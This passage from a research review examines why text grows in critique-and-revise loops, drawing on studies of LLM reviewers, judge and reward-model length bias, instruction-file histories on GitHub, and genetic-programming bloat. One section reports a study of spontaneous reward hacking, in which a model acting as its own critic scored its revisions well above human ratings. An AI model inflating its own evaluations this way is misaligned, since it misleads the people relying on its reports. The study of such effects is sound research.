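One study of answer keys seems at first to contradict the rest of this section. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models answer keys, each a list that was supposed to contain every word with a certain meaning, and asked them to criticise and repair each key. The correct keys came from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, and had three to eight words each. The researchers tested 240 keys in each of three conditions: correct, with two wrong words added, and with two right words removed.

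The reviewers were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. The last two columns of the table show how many changes they proposed to a key that was already correct.

| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Right words removed per correct key | Unsupported words added per correct key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| 14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
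| 72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

All three reviewers were far better at finding something to cut than something to add. Chen and colleagues conclude that repeated review will remove wrong entries and leave omissions in place. If the same held for prompts and prose, critique-and-revise loops should produce text that is too short.

A method for finding wrong items doesn't carry over directly to finding superfluous ones. A reviewer can test a wrong word in isolation by asking whether it has the meaning in question. A superfluous rule passes any such test, because whether it is superfluous depends on the rest of the prompt and on the tasks. For example, "Avoid technical terms" is sound advice, and a reviewer can't tell from its wording that another rule in the prompt already covers it.

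The answer keys contained no superfluous items, since leaving out any correct word would mean rejecting a valid answer. The 71 to 86 percent therefore measures how well models spot errors, not how well they spot bloat. Some bloat is visible in the text, as when two rules are nearly the same, but even then only a test can show whether the repetition helps.

The study's results on cutting by inspection are discouraging. The 7B reviewer removed an average of two correct words from keys that had at most eight words and needed no changes. Even the 72B reviewer removed about one. Some of the reviewers' success in catching wrong words must come from this general tendency to remove words. A later reviewer that sees only the shortened key has a 10 to 38 percent chance of restoring a missing word, so a bad cut will probably last.

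This also affects Chen and colleagues' formal account of repeated review. They assume that a reviewer that only cuts removes only wrong entries, so the share of all right answers that the list includes stays the same from round to round. One or two false removals per correct key would lower that share. A system they ran for school tests shows a similar shift towards leaving too much out. After each round of self-review, its answer keys had fewer wrong entries and more omissions. This evidence is weak, because the model that graded the keys repeated its own "fail" verdict on such items only 25 percent of the time.

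The 72B reviewer had the opposite problem. It restored more missing words than the smaller models, but it also proposed an average of more than five additions to each key that was already complete, enough to roughly double a key of medium length. Not all of these additions were mistakes, because WordNet leaves out some genuine synonyms. Still, a reviewer that finds omissions by adding freely will lengthen a complete text on every pass.

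Chen and colleagues found similar behaviour in GPT-5.1 on a task without that doubt. The keys listed the words in a 15-word set that satisfied a mechanical rule, such as containing a double letter, and the reviewer could see the whole set. GPT-5.1 caught 94 percent of the planted wrong words and restored 64 percent of the missing ones. It also proposed removals from 64 percent of the correct keys and additions to 54 percent. After subtracting these false alarms, the researchers put its detection at 30 points for wrong words and 9 points for omissions, though the 9 could be due to chance. The subtraction may understate how well it detects omissions, since adding any word to a complete key is much easier than finding the particular word that is missing.

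### Naming what has to be there

One reason reviewers struggle with omissions is that checking what is present can never certify that nothing is missing. Chen and colleagues show this with a reviewer who can tell perfectly whether any given word belongs on a list, but asks only about the words already there. Two correct lists might agree on all of those words and differ in what else they include, so the reviewer would get the same answers for both and could not tell which list it was supposed to have. To find a gap, the reviewer must first think of the missing item.

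Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model first list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then check the note for each fact. One version flagged 24.6 percent of notes with an omission and 2.7 percent of clean notes. Another put both steps into a single prompt, with room for the model to reason, and flagged 36.9 percent and 6.2 percent, respectively. Both versions still missed most omissions, but they separated flawed notes from clean ones much better than the eight original designs.

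The list accounted for only part of the improvement. On a smaller held-out set of notes, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 on omissions when comparing a flawed note with its clean version. Giving it the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.63, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. With extra reasoning but no list, the ordinary judge reached 0.67.

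A critique-and-revise loop could check its own cuts the same way, using the previous draft in place of the transcript. A model would list the draft's points and look for each one in the shorter version. This would be harder for instruction files, because the list would have to include the requirements behind the rules, which often nobody has written down.

Both methods usually missed the deletion when a note stated a fact twice and lost one of the statements. The version with separate checks flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged 4 of 57. Such a miss can be serious in a medical record, where a doctor may look for an examination finding under its proper heading, but in an essay an editor would often want to cut the repetition.

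## How judges come to accept the longer version

Text grows only if the judge accepts longer drafts over shorter ones. The judge can be a language model that compares two versions, a reward model (trained to score answers as people would), or a score on a small set of test cases. A judge that misses omissions may accept a draft that is too short.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews tests from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-4 tended to pick the longer of two answers of similar quality. Reward models from that period could also learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra text didn't help. But longer answers often contain more information, so a fair test has to separate length from quality.

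### Padding and completeness

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used two sets of answer pairs to test whether judges favor length or quality. In 50 pairs, a model wrote a short answer, averaging 64 words, and then an expansion, averaging 178, that was supposed to elaborate without adding facts. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete, averaging 485 words, and the other was the same answer cut to about 40 percent of its length. A judge that favors length alone should pick the longer text in both sets, while one that favors quality should pick it only in the set of 25.

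Soumik scored the padded pairs by subtracting the share of verdicts for the shorter text from the share for the longer one. A score of +1 means the judge always chose the longer text, and −1 means it always chose the shorter. The table gives this score under three prompts: a plain request for a verdict, a request to reason step by step first, and a combination of reasoning, scoring criteria and a second run with the answers in reverse order. The last column shows how often the judge chose the complete answer over the cut one under the plain prompt.

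| Judge | Plain prompt | Reasoning first | Combined | Chose complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

Under the plain prompt, three of the five judges preferred padding. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter text. With only 50 pairs, the margin of error is up to ±0.28, so neither of those two scores is clearly different from zero. All five judges usually recognised the complete answer, including the three that preferred padding.

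The combined prompt raised agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, from 58.0 to 69.5 percent for Claude and from 63.5 to 71.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But it reduced the preference for padding only in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and shifted Claude and GPT-4o towards the longer text. One reason may be that Soumik's scoring criteria included completeness and depth of reasoning but not brevity. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o shifted almost as far when the prompt asked only for reasoning.

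Sixteen of the 50 expansions were shorter than the answers they were meant to expand. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, so in those 16 the longer text was the original answer rather than the padded one. (The paper also claims that every model preferred concise answers, but its corrected figures contradict this.) The scores are good evidence that judges differ, but only rough estimates of how strongly each one favors padding.

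### Reward models that penalise length

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that reward models can err in the other direction. For each school maths problem in their test, they collected a wrong answer, a correct answer and a wordier version of the correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the wordier versions 477. They then measured how often five reward models scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

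| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer | Wordy, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, an older model, did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths. It did much better when the correct answer was wordy, so it was probably rewarding length rather than mathematics. The four newer models did worse on wordy answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. Some of the drop may be justified, though, because the small model that wrote the wordy versions could have introduced flaws.

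To correct the gap, the researchers found a direction in each model's internal activations that separated wordy answers from concise ones, then removed it. The gap narrowed in all five models, and the four newer ones kept their accuracy on concise answers to within a point. This method requires access to the model's internals.

Length still correlated with reward across the prompts in the RewardBench 2 benchmark, at between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer models. But those figures mix answers to different prompts, some of which may call for longer answers. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the average correlation ranged from −0.06 to +0.13 for general requests and stayed within 0.03 of zero for maths. The single-prompt figures are the better guide to critique-and-revise loops, which compare versions of one text.

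### How far the preference still holds in 2026

In one study, the most recent judges seem to have no length preference. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MT-Bench. They correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict, and no judge's correlation exceeded 0.011.

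All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21. Llama 3.3 70B, which had the strongest preference for padding, had a correlation of 0.001. Both results can be right because the studies used different kinds of pairs. MT-Bench answers come from different models and differ in quality as well as length, so a preference for padding could be hard to detect. Soumik's padded pairs differed in little besides length. A draft and its revision are usually more like those pairs, so Soumik's test is more relevant to a loop.

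The correlations are also oddly small. Even for a judge with no preference, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction across the 2,391 pairs in MT-Bench. The judges all saw the same pairs, so their correlations could all have fallen near zero together, but the result needs confirming with another measure and another rubric.

Judges may also respond to apparent information rather than length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examines judges that compare answers about images and tend to favor the more informative one. When the more informative answer was misleading in 32 percent of pairs, the judges were right more than 65 percent of the time. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy fell to slightly above guessing. If judges of ordinary prose behave similarly, a reviser could win by adding specific but false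 details.

It is no longer safe to assume that a judge does or does not prefer longer text. Some reward models now penalise length, while three of five language-model judges preferred padded text in a controlled test. That test used models from 2025 or earlier, and the results for 2026 models come from a less suitable test. Anyone running a loop can check their own judge by asking it to compare drafts with padded copies.

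A loop should also vary the order in which the judge sees the drafts. In Norman and colleagues' test, Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position about 69 percent of the time. If the revision always appears in the same position, a judge like that will systematically favor either the new text or the old. Repeating the same comparison won't expose the bias, because this model almost always repeated its verdicts.

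### When the same model revises and judges

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model play both critic and reviser for five rounds, starting with 23 college application essays written by people. The critic commented on each draft and scored it from 1 to 10, but every revision became the next draft whatever its score. Three human readers also scored each essay using the same rubric, without seeing the earlier drafts.

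The critic and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the critic's scores then rose well above the readers' and stayed high, while the readers' scores fell in the last round. A judge that relied on the critic's scores would have kept revisions that people liked less. GPT-4's scores were also too generous, but the readers' scores rose in the later rounds, so the two did not move in opposite directions.

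Whether the two roles saw the same amount of history mattered more than how much they saw. Pan and colleagues let each role see either one or three earlier rounds. GPT-3.5's scores diverged from the human scores when both roles saw the same number of rounds, but the gap was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. The researchers suspect that the two roles misread the rubric in the same way when they have the same context. A separate copy of the judge that saw each essay without any history gave scores close to the human ones, so judging each draft in a fresh session seems a sensible precaution.

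These results are ratings, not measurements of length, but the rubric suggests a link between the two. It covered grammar and punctuation, development of ideas, vivid detail and the writer's voice, with no separate score for brevity. With GPT-3.5, human readers' scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. Their other scores levelled off after one round or fell in the last few rounds. Continued elaboration would produce this pattern, but so would other kinds of bad editing.

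A critique-and-revise loop can also shorten text. In *Refine-n-Judge*, Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025) had one model revise an answer and then choose between the old and new versions. The criteria included conciseness, and the loop stopped at the first rejected revision or after ten rounds. It shortened deliberately wordy answers by 52 percent on average. The researchers also compared it with a loop that kept every revision. GPT-4 preferred the answers from the loop with judging up to 72.5 percent of the time, but no human readers checked that preference.

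Cayir and colleagues then showed the judge the same pairs again, in random order. It chose the first revision again every time, but by the fourth revision it repeated its earlier choice only 80 percent of the time. On the comparison that had ended the loop, it repeated its choice close to 50 percent of the time, so it was more or less guessing.

This makes the stopping rule important. If a judge accepts pointless revisions half the time, then on average a loop that ends at the first rejection will accept one more of them, while a loop that runs for a fixed ten rounds will accept half of those proposed in the remaining rounds.

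### How a long prompt can win by luck

Replacing the judge with a test score removes any taste for padding but introduces noise. Suppose a program tries ten versions of a prompt, each of which truly gets 70 percent of tasks right, on 30 test items. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{30}} \approx 0.084$$

or about 8 points. The best of the ten will score 82 percent on average, so the winner looks 12 points better than it is.

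If nine of the ten versions are longer than the current prompt, and the program breaks ties at random, a longer one will win nine times out of ten. Chance doesn't favor length itself, but when noise decides the winner, the result reflects the reviser's habit of writing longer versions.

Chance can make a longer prompt win even when the current one is better. Suppose the current prompt's true accuracy is 75 percent and that of each of the nine longer ones is 70 percent. At least one of the nine will still outscore it about 71 percent of the time. With 300 test items, this falls to about 33 percent. These figures treat the scores as independent, which overstates the problem somewhat, because versions tested on the same items tend to fail on the same ones. Even so, by Soumik's calculation, 400 items judged under both conditions can reliably detect only differences of about 4 to 5 points or more.

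A prompt can also keep its place because of a lucky score. Suppose the winner got 25 of 30 items right, and the program keeps that score instead of testing the prompt again. One shorter version that is equally good has a 3 percent chance of beating it. If the reviser offers nine longer versions that are also equally good, the chance that at least one of them beats it is 24 percent. Retesting the leading candidates on fresh items reduces the advantage of having more tries.

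### A slight preference over ten rounds

Even a small bias in the judge can add up. Suppose that each round offers two revisions, one 10 percent longer than the current draft and one 10 percent shorter. If $b$ is the judge's preference for the longer text on Soumik's scale, the expected length after ten rounds is

$$L_{10} = L_0 (1 + 0.1b)^{10}$$

If a judge picks the longer version 55 percent of the time, $b$ is 0.10 and a 500-word draft grows to about 552 words. The table compares this with a loop that offers only additions, where the judge chooses between the current draft and a version 10 percent longer. The table assumes no ties and a constant preference.

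| Judge's preference for longer text | Words after ten rounds, longer against shorter | Words after ten rounds, longer against current |
|---|---|---|
| −0.12 | 443 | 769 |
| 0 | 500 | 814 |
| +0.10 | 552 | 854 |
| +0.24 | 634 | 912 |
| +0.44 | 769 | 1,002 |

The values −0.12, +0.24 and +0.44 match the plain-prompt scores of Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Those scores come from pairs in which one text was on average nearly three times as long as the other. The same judges might show a weaker preference when the lengths differ by only 10 percent, so the table is illustrative and does not forecast those models' behavior.

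The revisions a judge is offered matter at least as much as its preference. When every revision is longer, even a judge that leans towards shorter text lets the draft grow by more than half. Rejecting an addition only keeps the draft at its current length, and the judge is never offered a cut.

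## How small accepted additions accumulate

A text grows without limit over many rounds if a share of the additions is never removed. Chakrabarti modeled this process and fitted the model to the histories of instruction files on GitHub.

### A chance of deletion that falls with age

Suppose that maintainers add $A$ instructions to a file at every revision. An instruction's age is the number of revisions since they added it. The deletion hazard, $h(a)$, is the chance that they delete it at age $a$, given that it has lasted that long. Chakrabarti treats this as the product of two chances:

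$$h(a) \approx \bar{\rho}(a)\, s(a)$$

Here $s(a)$ is the chance that the instruction is excess, and $\bar{\rho}(a)$ is the chance that maintainers can still recover why someone wrote it. Both conditions have to be true because, according to Chakrabarti, checking a deletion without knowing the reason for the instruction takes too many tests.

In the model, the reason fades by the same proportion at each revision, so $\bar{\rho}(a) = e^{-ba}$. If $s$ stays constant, the hazard is $se^{-ba}$. With Chakrabarti's estimates of $b = 0.222$ and $s = 0.072$, the hazard halves about every 3.1 revisions, falling from 5.8 percent at age 1 to 2.4 percent at age 5 and 0.8 percent at age 10.

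An instruction reaches age $a$ only by escaping deletion at every revision on the way, which has the probability

$$S(a) = \prod_{k=1}^{a} \left(1 - h(k)\right)$$

To get the expected size of the file after $t$ revisions, add up the survivors from each revision's batch:

$$\mathrm{E}|D_t| = A \sum_{a=0}^{t-1} S(a)$$

With the falling hazard, the chances of deletion over an instruction's whole future add up to only about 0.29. Most instructions therefore escape for ever. Multiplying out the survival probabilities gives

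$$S_\infty = \prod_{k=1}^{\infty} \left(1 - 0.072\,e^{-0.222k}\right) \approx 0.745$$

If maintainers add five instructions per revision, about 3.7 of them are permanent. After 100 revisions, the file holds about 5 × 0.745 × 100 ≈ 370 permanent instructions, plus a few that maintainers will delete later. The file grows without limit even if $s$ varies, because the fading of the reason is enough to keep the sum of the hazards finite.

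If the hazard is constant instead, survival to age $a$ is $(1-h)^a$, which shrinks to zero, and the size settles at $A/h$. With a hazard of 7.2 percent, that is 5/0.072, or about 70 instructions. At that size, maintainers delete five instructions per revision, as many as they add.

This comparison overstates the effect of a falling hazard, because 7.2 percent is the falling hazard's starting value, not its average. The constant hazard that best fits Chakrabarti's data is about 3 percent, and a file with that hazard settles at about 167 instructions. The table gives the expected size of a file that starts empty and gains five instructions per revision.

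| Revisions | Falling hazard | Constant 7.2% | Constant 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43 | 37 | 44 |
| 20 | 80 | 54 | 76 |
| 50 | 192 | 68 | 130 |
| 100 | 378 | 69 | 159 |
| 200 | 751 | 69 | 166 |

For the first 20 revisions, the falling hazard and the constant 3 percent hazard produce files of almost the same size. File size can distinguish them only over long histories, which are scarce. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025), only 10 of the AGENTS.md files studied, or 6 percent, had at least ten commits (saved changes to the project). Growth without limit is therefore an extrapolation from the hazard at fairly young ages.

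Chakrabarti compared five possible shapes for the hazard. The geometric shape described above fit the observed deletion rates best, with an $R^2$ of 0.815. The next best, in which the hazard falls more slowly and files eventually settle, had an $R^2$ of 0.291. The gap was smaller when the repositories were pooled a second way, with 0.658 for the geometric shape and 0.543 for one in which some instructions are more fragile than others. Under that alternative, maintainers would eventually delete every instruction, but so slowly that files would still grow without limit. Unlimited growth is therefore a somewhat safer conclusion than the 74.5 percent figure.

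### What the file histories show

Chakrabarti's program tracked instructions through the 1,867 repositories by splitting each saved version of a file into single instructions and matching them to the next version by their wording. It counted an instruction without a match as gone. In a hand-checked sample of 50 pairs of versions, every match the program made was correct, and it found 93.3 percent of the correct matches.

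About 125,000 of the 247,694 instruction lifetimes had ended by the last version on record. Rewrites accounted for 67.2 percent of those endings. Chakrabarti counted a commit as a rewrite if it removed at least 75 percent of the instructions in a file that had at least five. Another 682 instructions moved to a neighbouring file. The remaining 40,355 were ordinary deletions. Chakrabarti counted only these towards the hazard, reasoning that someone who throws out most of a file isn't judging each instruction separately.

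The 74.5 percent is therefore the share of instructions that maintainers never delete outside a rewrite. Some of those instructions may no longer be there, since about half of all the instructions in the study had already gone. The model describes how a file grows if nobody ever rewrites it.

The headline growth of 226 percent is the highest point on a curve that averages all the files. The median file with more than one version gained only 19 percent, so a minority of files that grew enormously must account for much of the average. Among repositories with several versions on record, 64.3 percent gained instructions and 26.6 percent lost them, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of growth as nearly monotonic.

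Excluding rewrites, files gained a net 4.7 instructions per commit. Instructions got only about 5 percent longer over a file's lifetime, so files grew mainly by gaining more of them. One file in ten had 131 or more instructions in its last version.

### Rewrite and regrowth

Chakrabarti found 1,077 rewrites. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, and 30.6 percent left no instructions in the file. Chakrabarti concludes that maintainers rewrite files because the files have grown too long. The evidence for this motive is thin, because only 5 percent of the comm
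 subject lines mention length or trimming. None mentions that the file had stopped working, but most give neither reason.

Some apparent rewrites may be mergers of two instruction files. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) surveyed 22,854 popular repositories and found 2,388 with both a CLAUDE.md and an AGENTS.md. In 1,540 of them, CLAUDE.md just pointed to AGENTS.md. Replacing a full CLAUDE.md with a one-line pointer would look like a rewrite, even if the agent still received the same instructions. Chakrabarti found text moving to a neighbouring file in only 3.3 percent of rewrites, which suggests such cases are uncommon. But that check might miss a merger if AGENTS.md already covered the same points in other words.

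Chakrabarti followed 52 files for the ten commits before and the ten commits after their first rewrite. The median file grew by 2.8 percent per commit before the rewrite, lost 73.1 percent of its instructions in the rewrite, and then grew by 4.8 percent per commit.

Regrowth looks faster partly because it is measured in percentages, and a small file needs fewer new instructions to grow by 5 percent. If the size just before the rewrite is 100, the median file grew from 79 to 100 over the ten commits before the rewrite and from 27 to 39 over the ten after, so it gained less after the rewrite. A larger group of 111 files, followed for five commits on each side, shows the opposite, with a gain of 11 points before and 18 after. When Chakrabarti lowered the threshold for a rewrite to 25 percent of a file's instructions, growth was no longer faster after a rewrite. The data support the claim that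 growth resumes after a rewrite, but they are too mixed to establish that it speeds up.

Some of the regrowth looks like repair. Of the instructions maintainers added that restated an earlier one, 60 percent restored something a rewrite had removed, as we would expect if rewrites remove needed rules along with surplus ones.

### Whether forgetting explains it

The falling hazard fits the idea that maintainers forget why rules exist, but other processes could also produce it. Chakrabarti tested four.

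If maintainers deleted rules because the rules went stale or the project moved on to other concerns, they should delete old rules more often than new ones, but they delete new ones more often. Authors also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. Forgetting would explain that, because authors are more likely to remember what a rule was for.

A third possibility is that maintainers make a fixed number of deletions however long the file is, so each instruction is less likely to be deleted as the file grows. If each instruction instead had its own risk of deletion, regardless of file length, deletions would rise in proportion to length. They actually rose roughly as length to the power of 0.74, so a file twice as long had about 1.7 times as many. Limited effort may therefore play a part, but older instructions were still less likely to be deleted when Chakrabarti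 compared files of similar size.

The fourth explanation is harder to dismiss. Maintainers may delete poor rules early, leaving those they have good reason to keep. The average hazard would then fall with age even if nobody forgot anything. Chakrabarti found that differences between files in how readily maintainers delete rules accounted for only 4.8 percent of the decline, but that test leaves out differences between rules in the same file. The evidence on those comes from comparing the shapes of the hazard, where the second pooling method gave a fairly close result.

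The file may have grown for good reasons if old rules survive because they are useful, but many of them may be bloat if they survive because nobody remembers their purpose.

Early deletions may also be tidying. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 100 commits to such files by hand. Commits that deleted single lines came a median of 16.6 hours after the previous edit, compared with 36.7 hours for all the commits. The researchers read this as localised cleanup. Someone who adds a rule and corrects it the next morning would produce a high deletion hazard for young lines, regardless of what they remember a year later. However, the sample contained only 15 such deletions, and the gap measures time since the last edit, not the age of the deleted line.

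The two largest studies disagree on how often the reason for a rule is missing. Chakrabarti searched for phrases such as "because" and "so that" and found them in 0.9 percent of instructions. Zarzycki used language models to classify statements and found that 74 percent of directives included no reason, so about a quarter did. A keyword search will miss many reasons, so the true share is probably well above 0.9 percent. But a general reason may not tell a maintainer when a rule is safe to delete, and only 10.8 percent of repositories in Zarzycki's survey cited an incident or other evidence for any rule.

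Chakrabarti's paper is a single-author preprint, and this part of it relies on correlations. Only an experiment can show that forgetting causes the growth. Chakrabarti ran one in which maintainers could leave explanatory comments, and a later section describes it.

The histories also mix human and model maintainers. In Zarzycki's survey, 24.5 percent of the 106,279 commits that touched these files carried a coding agent's signature, and the true share is higher because not every tool leaves one. Chakrabarti's field data don't separate the two, so they can't show whether models prune less than people do.

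### Other evidence on changing instructions

Other studies also find more additions than deletions. In Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' sample of 100 commits, 66 added instructions, 32 modified existing ones and 19 deleted some (a commit could do more than one). The typical commit removed fewer than 15 words. The median commit to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words.

In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) counted section headings in changes to 448 files. Developers added 4,297 headings and deleted 1,099, and additions outnumbered deletions in all 16 subject categories. These counts exaggerate the imbalance if they include the changes that first created the files. The median share of changed lines that were deletions was zero in AGENTS.md files but about 40 percent in the older .cursorrules format. Only one change was recorded for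 40.4 percent of the files, so many of them had little chance to accumulate anything.

These studies are not fully independent because they all draw on AIDev, a dataset of code changes submitted by agents. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues took their list of repositories from it, Chakrabarti reused that list, and Shanto and colleagues also used AIDev. The studies' findings may agree partly because of which projects AIDev contains.

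The companies that make coding agents treat their own built-in instructions differently. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, intercepted what five agents sent to their models across 1,886 releases. From one release to the next, developers added 3,108 sentences or similar pieces of instruction text and removed 2,751, nearly one removal for every addition. (Some of those removals are really rewording, because a sentence that changed by more than half counted as one removal and one addition.)

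Total request size still grew in four of the five agents, by factors of 1.4 to 7.8, while OpenCode's shrank by almost a quarter. In Claude Code and Qwen Code, tool descriptions accounted for the largest part of the growth. One release of Claude Code replaced 18 tool descriptions with a single search tool, which cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380, but the next day's release restored the descriptions.

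These developers may remove more partly because they are less likely to forget why an instruction was added. For the four agents with public code, Paixão and colleagues found that 48 percent of changes came with a direct explanation of why the instructions had changed, a better record than most project files have. But companies that sell or maintain an agent probably also test its instructions more, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of keeping records. It does show that instructions don't inevitably accumulate when people maintain them over many versions.

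The evidence is mixed on how much harm the accumulated rules do. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes an outdated instruction that stayed in place through two later edits of the same file. It also cites tests in which agents obeyed an instruction that conflicted with the code. However, *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites an experiment with 1,650 sessions that found no significant effect of a file's length on how well agents followed instructions. These findings are compatible, since one wrong rule can mislead an agent even if many harmless ones have no measurable effect.

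None of these studies sorts additions by whether the project needed them. In *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026) plan to classify changes by purpose, for example separating corrections from additions, and to compare the quality of the code that agents write afterwards.

### Bloat in genetic programming

Researchers met a similar problem long before language models, in genetic programming, which evolves computer programs through random edits and selection. Each program is a tree of operations. A typical edit replaces one branch with a random branch or a branch from another program, and selection favours the programs that do best at a task. The programs tend to grow. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) quotes Poli and colleagues, who defined bloat as "program growth without (significant) return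 in terms of fitness".

Much of the extra code is inactive. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) describes runs in which the working part of a program stayed within a few hundred operations and changed little over thousands of generations, while large branches below it had no effect.

*Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013) lists at least seven theories of why this happens. The removal-bias theory is the most relevant to text. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) explains that inactive code tends to be low in the tree, in branches that are smaller than average. Removing a large branch will therefore usually remove working code, and selection will reject the result, while replacing a small inactive branch does no harm, however large the replacement.

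A small program shows how this leads to growth:

$$x + 0 \times (a + b)$$

Its output is always $x$, because the part in brackets is multiplied by zero. As a tree it has seven nodes, one for each symbol apart from the brackets, and each node is the top of a branch. The seven branches have 7, 5, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 nodes, an average of 2.71.

Now replace a random branch with a random branch from another copy of the same program. On average, the edit removes 2.71 nodes and inserts 2.71, so without selection the program doesn't grow. But only three branches can take any replacement without changing the output: $a$, $b$ and $(a + b)$. Their average size is 1.67 nodes. If selection rejects harmful edits, each accepted swap at one of these places adds about one node on average. (A few other swaps also happen to preserve the output, but their gains and losses cancel out.)

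The edits favour neither growth nor shrinkage, and the growth comes from rejecting harmful cuts. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) reports a consistent result by Tackett, who found that programs grew in proportion to the strength of selection and did not bloat when selection ignored fitness.

Part of this applies to instructions too. Suppose one rule in five is surplus, and the surplus rules are scattered at random. Cutting one rule at random is harmless 20 percent of the time, but cutting three at random is harmless less than 1 percent of the time. Adding three rules may well do no harm. A judge that rejects every harmful change would then accept large additions but only small cuts.

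Accumulation also depends on how the loop handles ties. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* distinguishes systems that accept any version that is no worse from systems that accept only a better one. The first kind accepts additions that do nothing. The second rejects them, but it also rejects deletions of useless material already in the program, because they don't improve the score. To remove surplus rules, a loop would have to accept a shorter version on a tie and reject a longer one.

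Even in genetic programming, growth is sometimes limited. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) proves that, on two simple problems, a system that edits one program at a time keeps bloat within modest bounds while it searches for a solution.

### Where the analogy fails

The most important difference is that a model's edits aren't random. A model can identify a rule that repeats another and propose deleting the duplicate. It can also propose mostly additions, which can lengthen a text even in a loop that keeps every version, whereas random edits need selection to produce growth.

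Inactive code is also a poor analogy for surplus text. Nothing inside the brackets in the example can affect the output, but a model reads every rule in its prompt, and a surplus rule may distract it or change how it interprets another. Surplus sentences in an essay take up the reader's time. A good judge would count these harms against an addition from the start.

Another theory is that inactive code protects a program by absorbing mutations that might otherwise damage it. *The Struggle for Existence* (2023) found that longer programs gained an advantage when each program could have only one mutation, but not when every instruction had its own chance of mutating. A reviser that changes one passage per round might leave most of a long text alone, but one that rewrites the whole text each time would give no such protection.

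Finally, large cuts accounted for two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared from Chakrabarti's files, although the removal-bias theory predicts that such cuts will rarely survive. Genetic programming uses a score to determine whether to keep each new program. Most maintainers of instruction files have no such score, so they can delete needed rules and add them back later.

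## Measuring growth from round to round in revised prose

Chakrabarti could measure the growth of instruction files by counting instructions. Essays and abstracts have no such unit, so anyone who suspects that a revision loop is bloating them has to decide what to count. Word counts are easy to collect but don't distinguish useful additions from padding. Measures that do are slow and depend partly on judgement.

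### Five measures

| Measure | How to get it | What it misses | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length relative to the first draft | Divide the current word count by the first draft's | Whether the added words are useful | In every loop, as a first check |
| Words inserted and deleted per round | Run a file-comparison program on consecutive drafts | A moved or reworded sentence counts as both a deletion and an insertion | To see whether a text grows because the loop adds a lot or because it cuts little |
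| Normalised edit distance | Count the fewest single-character edits that turn one draft into the next, then divide by the length of the longer one | Direction, since growth, cutting and rewording can all give the same figure | To decide when to stop |
| Distinct claims per 100 words | List the separate statements and count each one once | Whether a claim is true or wanted, and anything that isn't a claim, such as a helpful example | To tell padding from new content |
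| Share of sentences removable without loss | Delete sentences one at a time and have a reader check what remains | Padding inside sentences that have to stay | On final drafts or a small sample, because it takes so much reading |

The last measure is the closest to the definition of bloat, and is roughly the prose equivalent of excess size in instructions. As with duplicate rules, deletions must be cumulative, and the reader should work from a list of the full draft's claims. Even then, two readers may disagree about what counts as a loss.

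Claim counts have a similar problem because people divide sentences into claims differently. The same person, or the same model with the same prompt, should therefore count both drafts. The count should exclude claims that the reviser invented, since they could otherwise raise the score.

### A text that grows by 20 percent a round

Suppose a 200-word text grows by 20 percent in each of five rounds:

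$$200 \times 1.2^5 \approx 498$$

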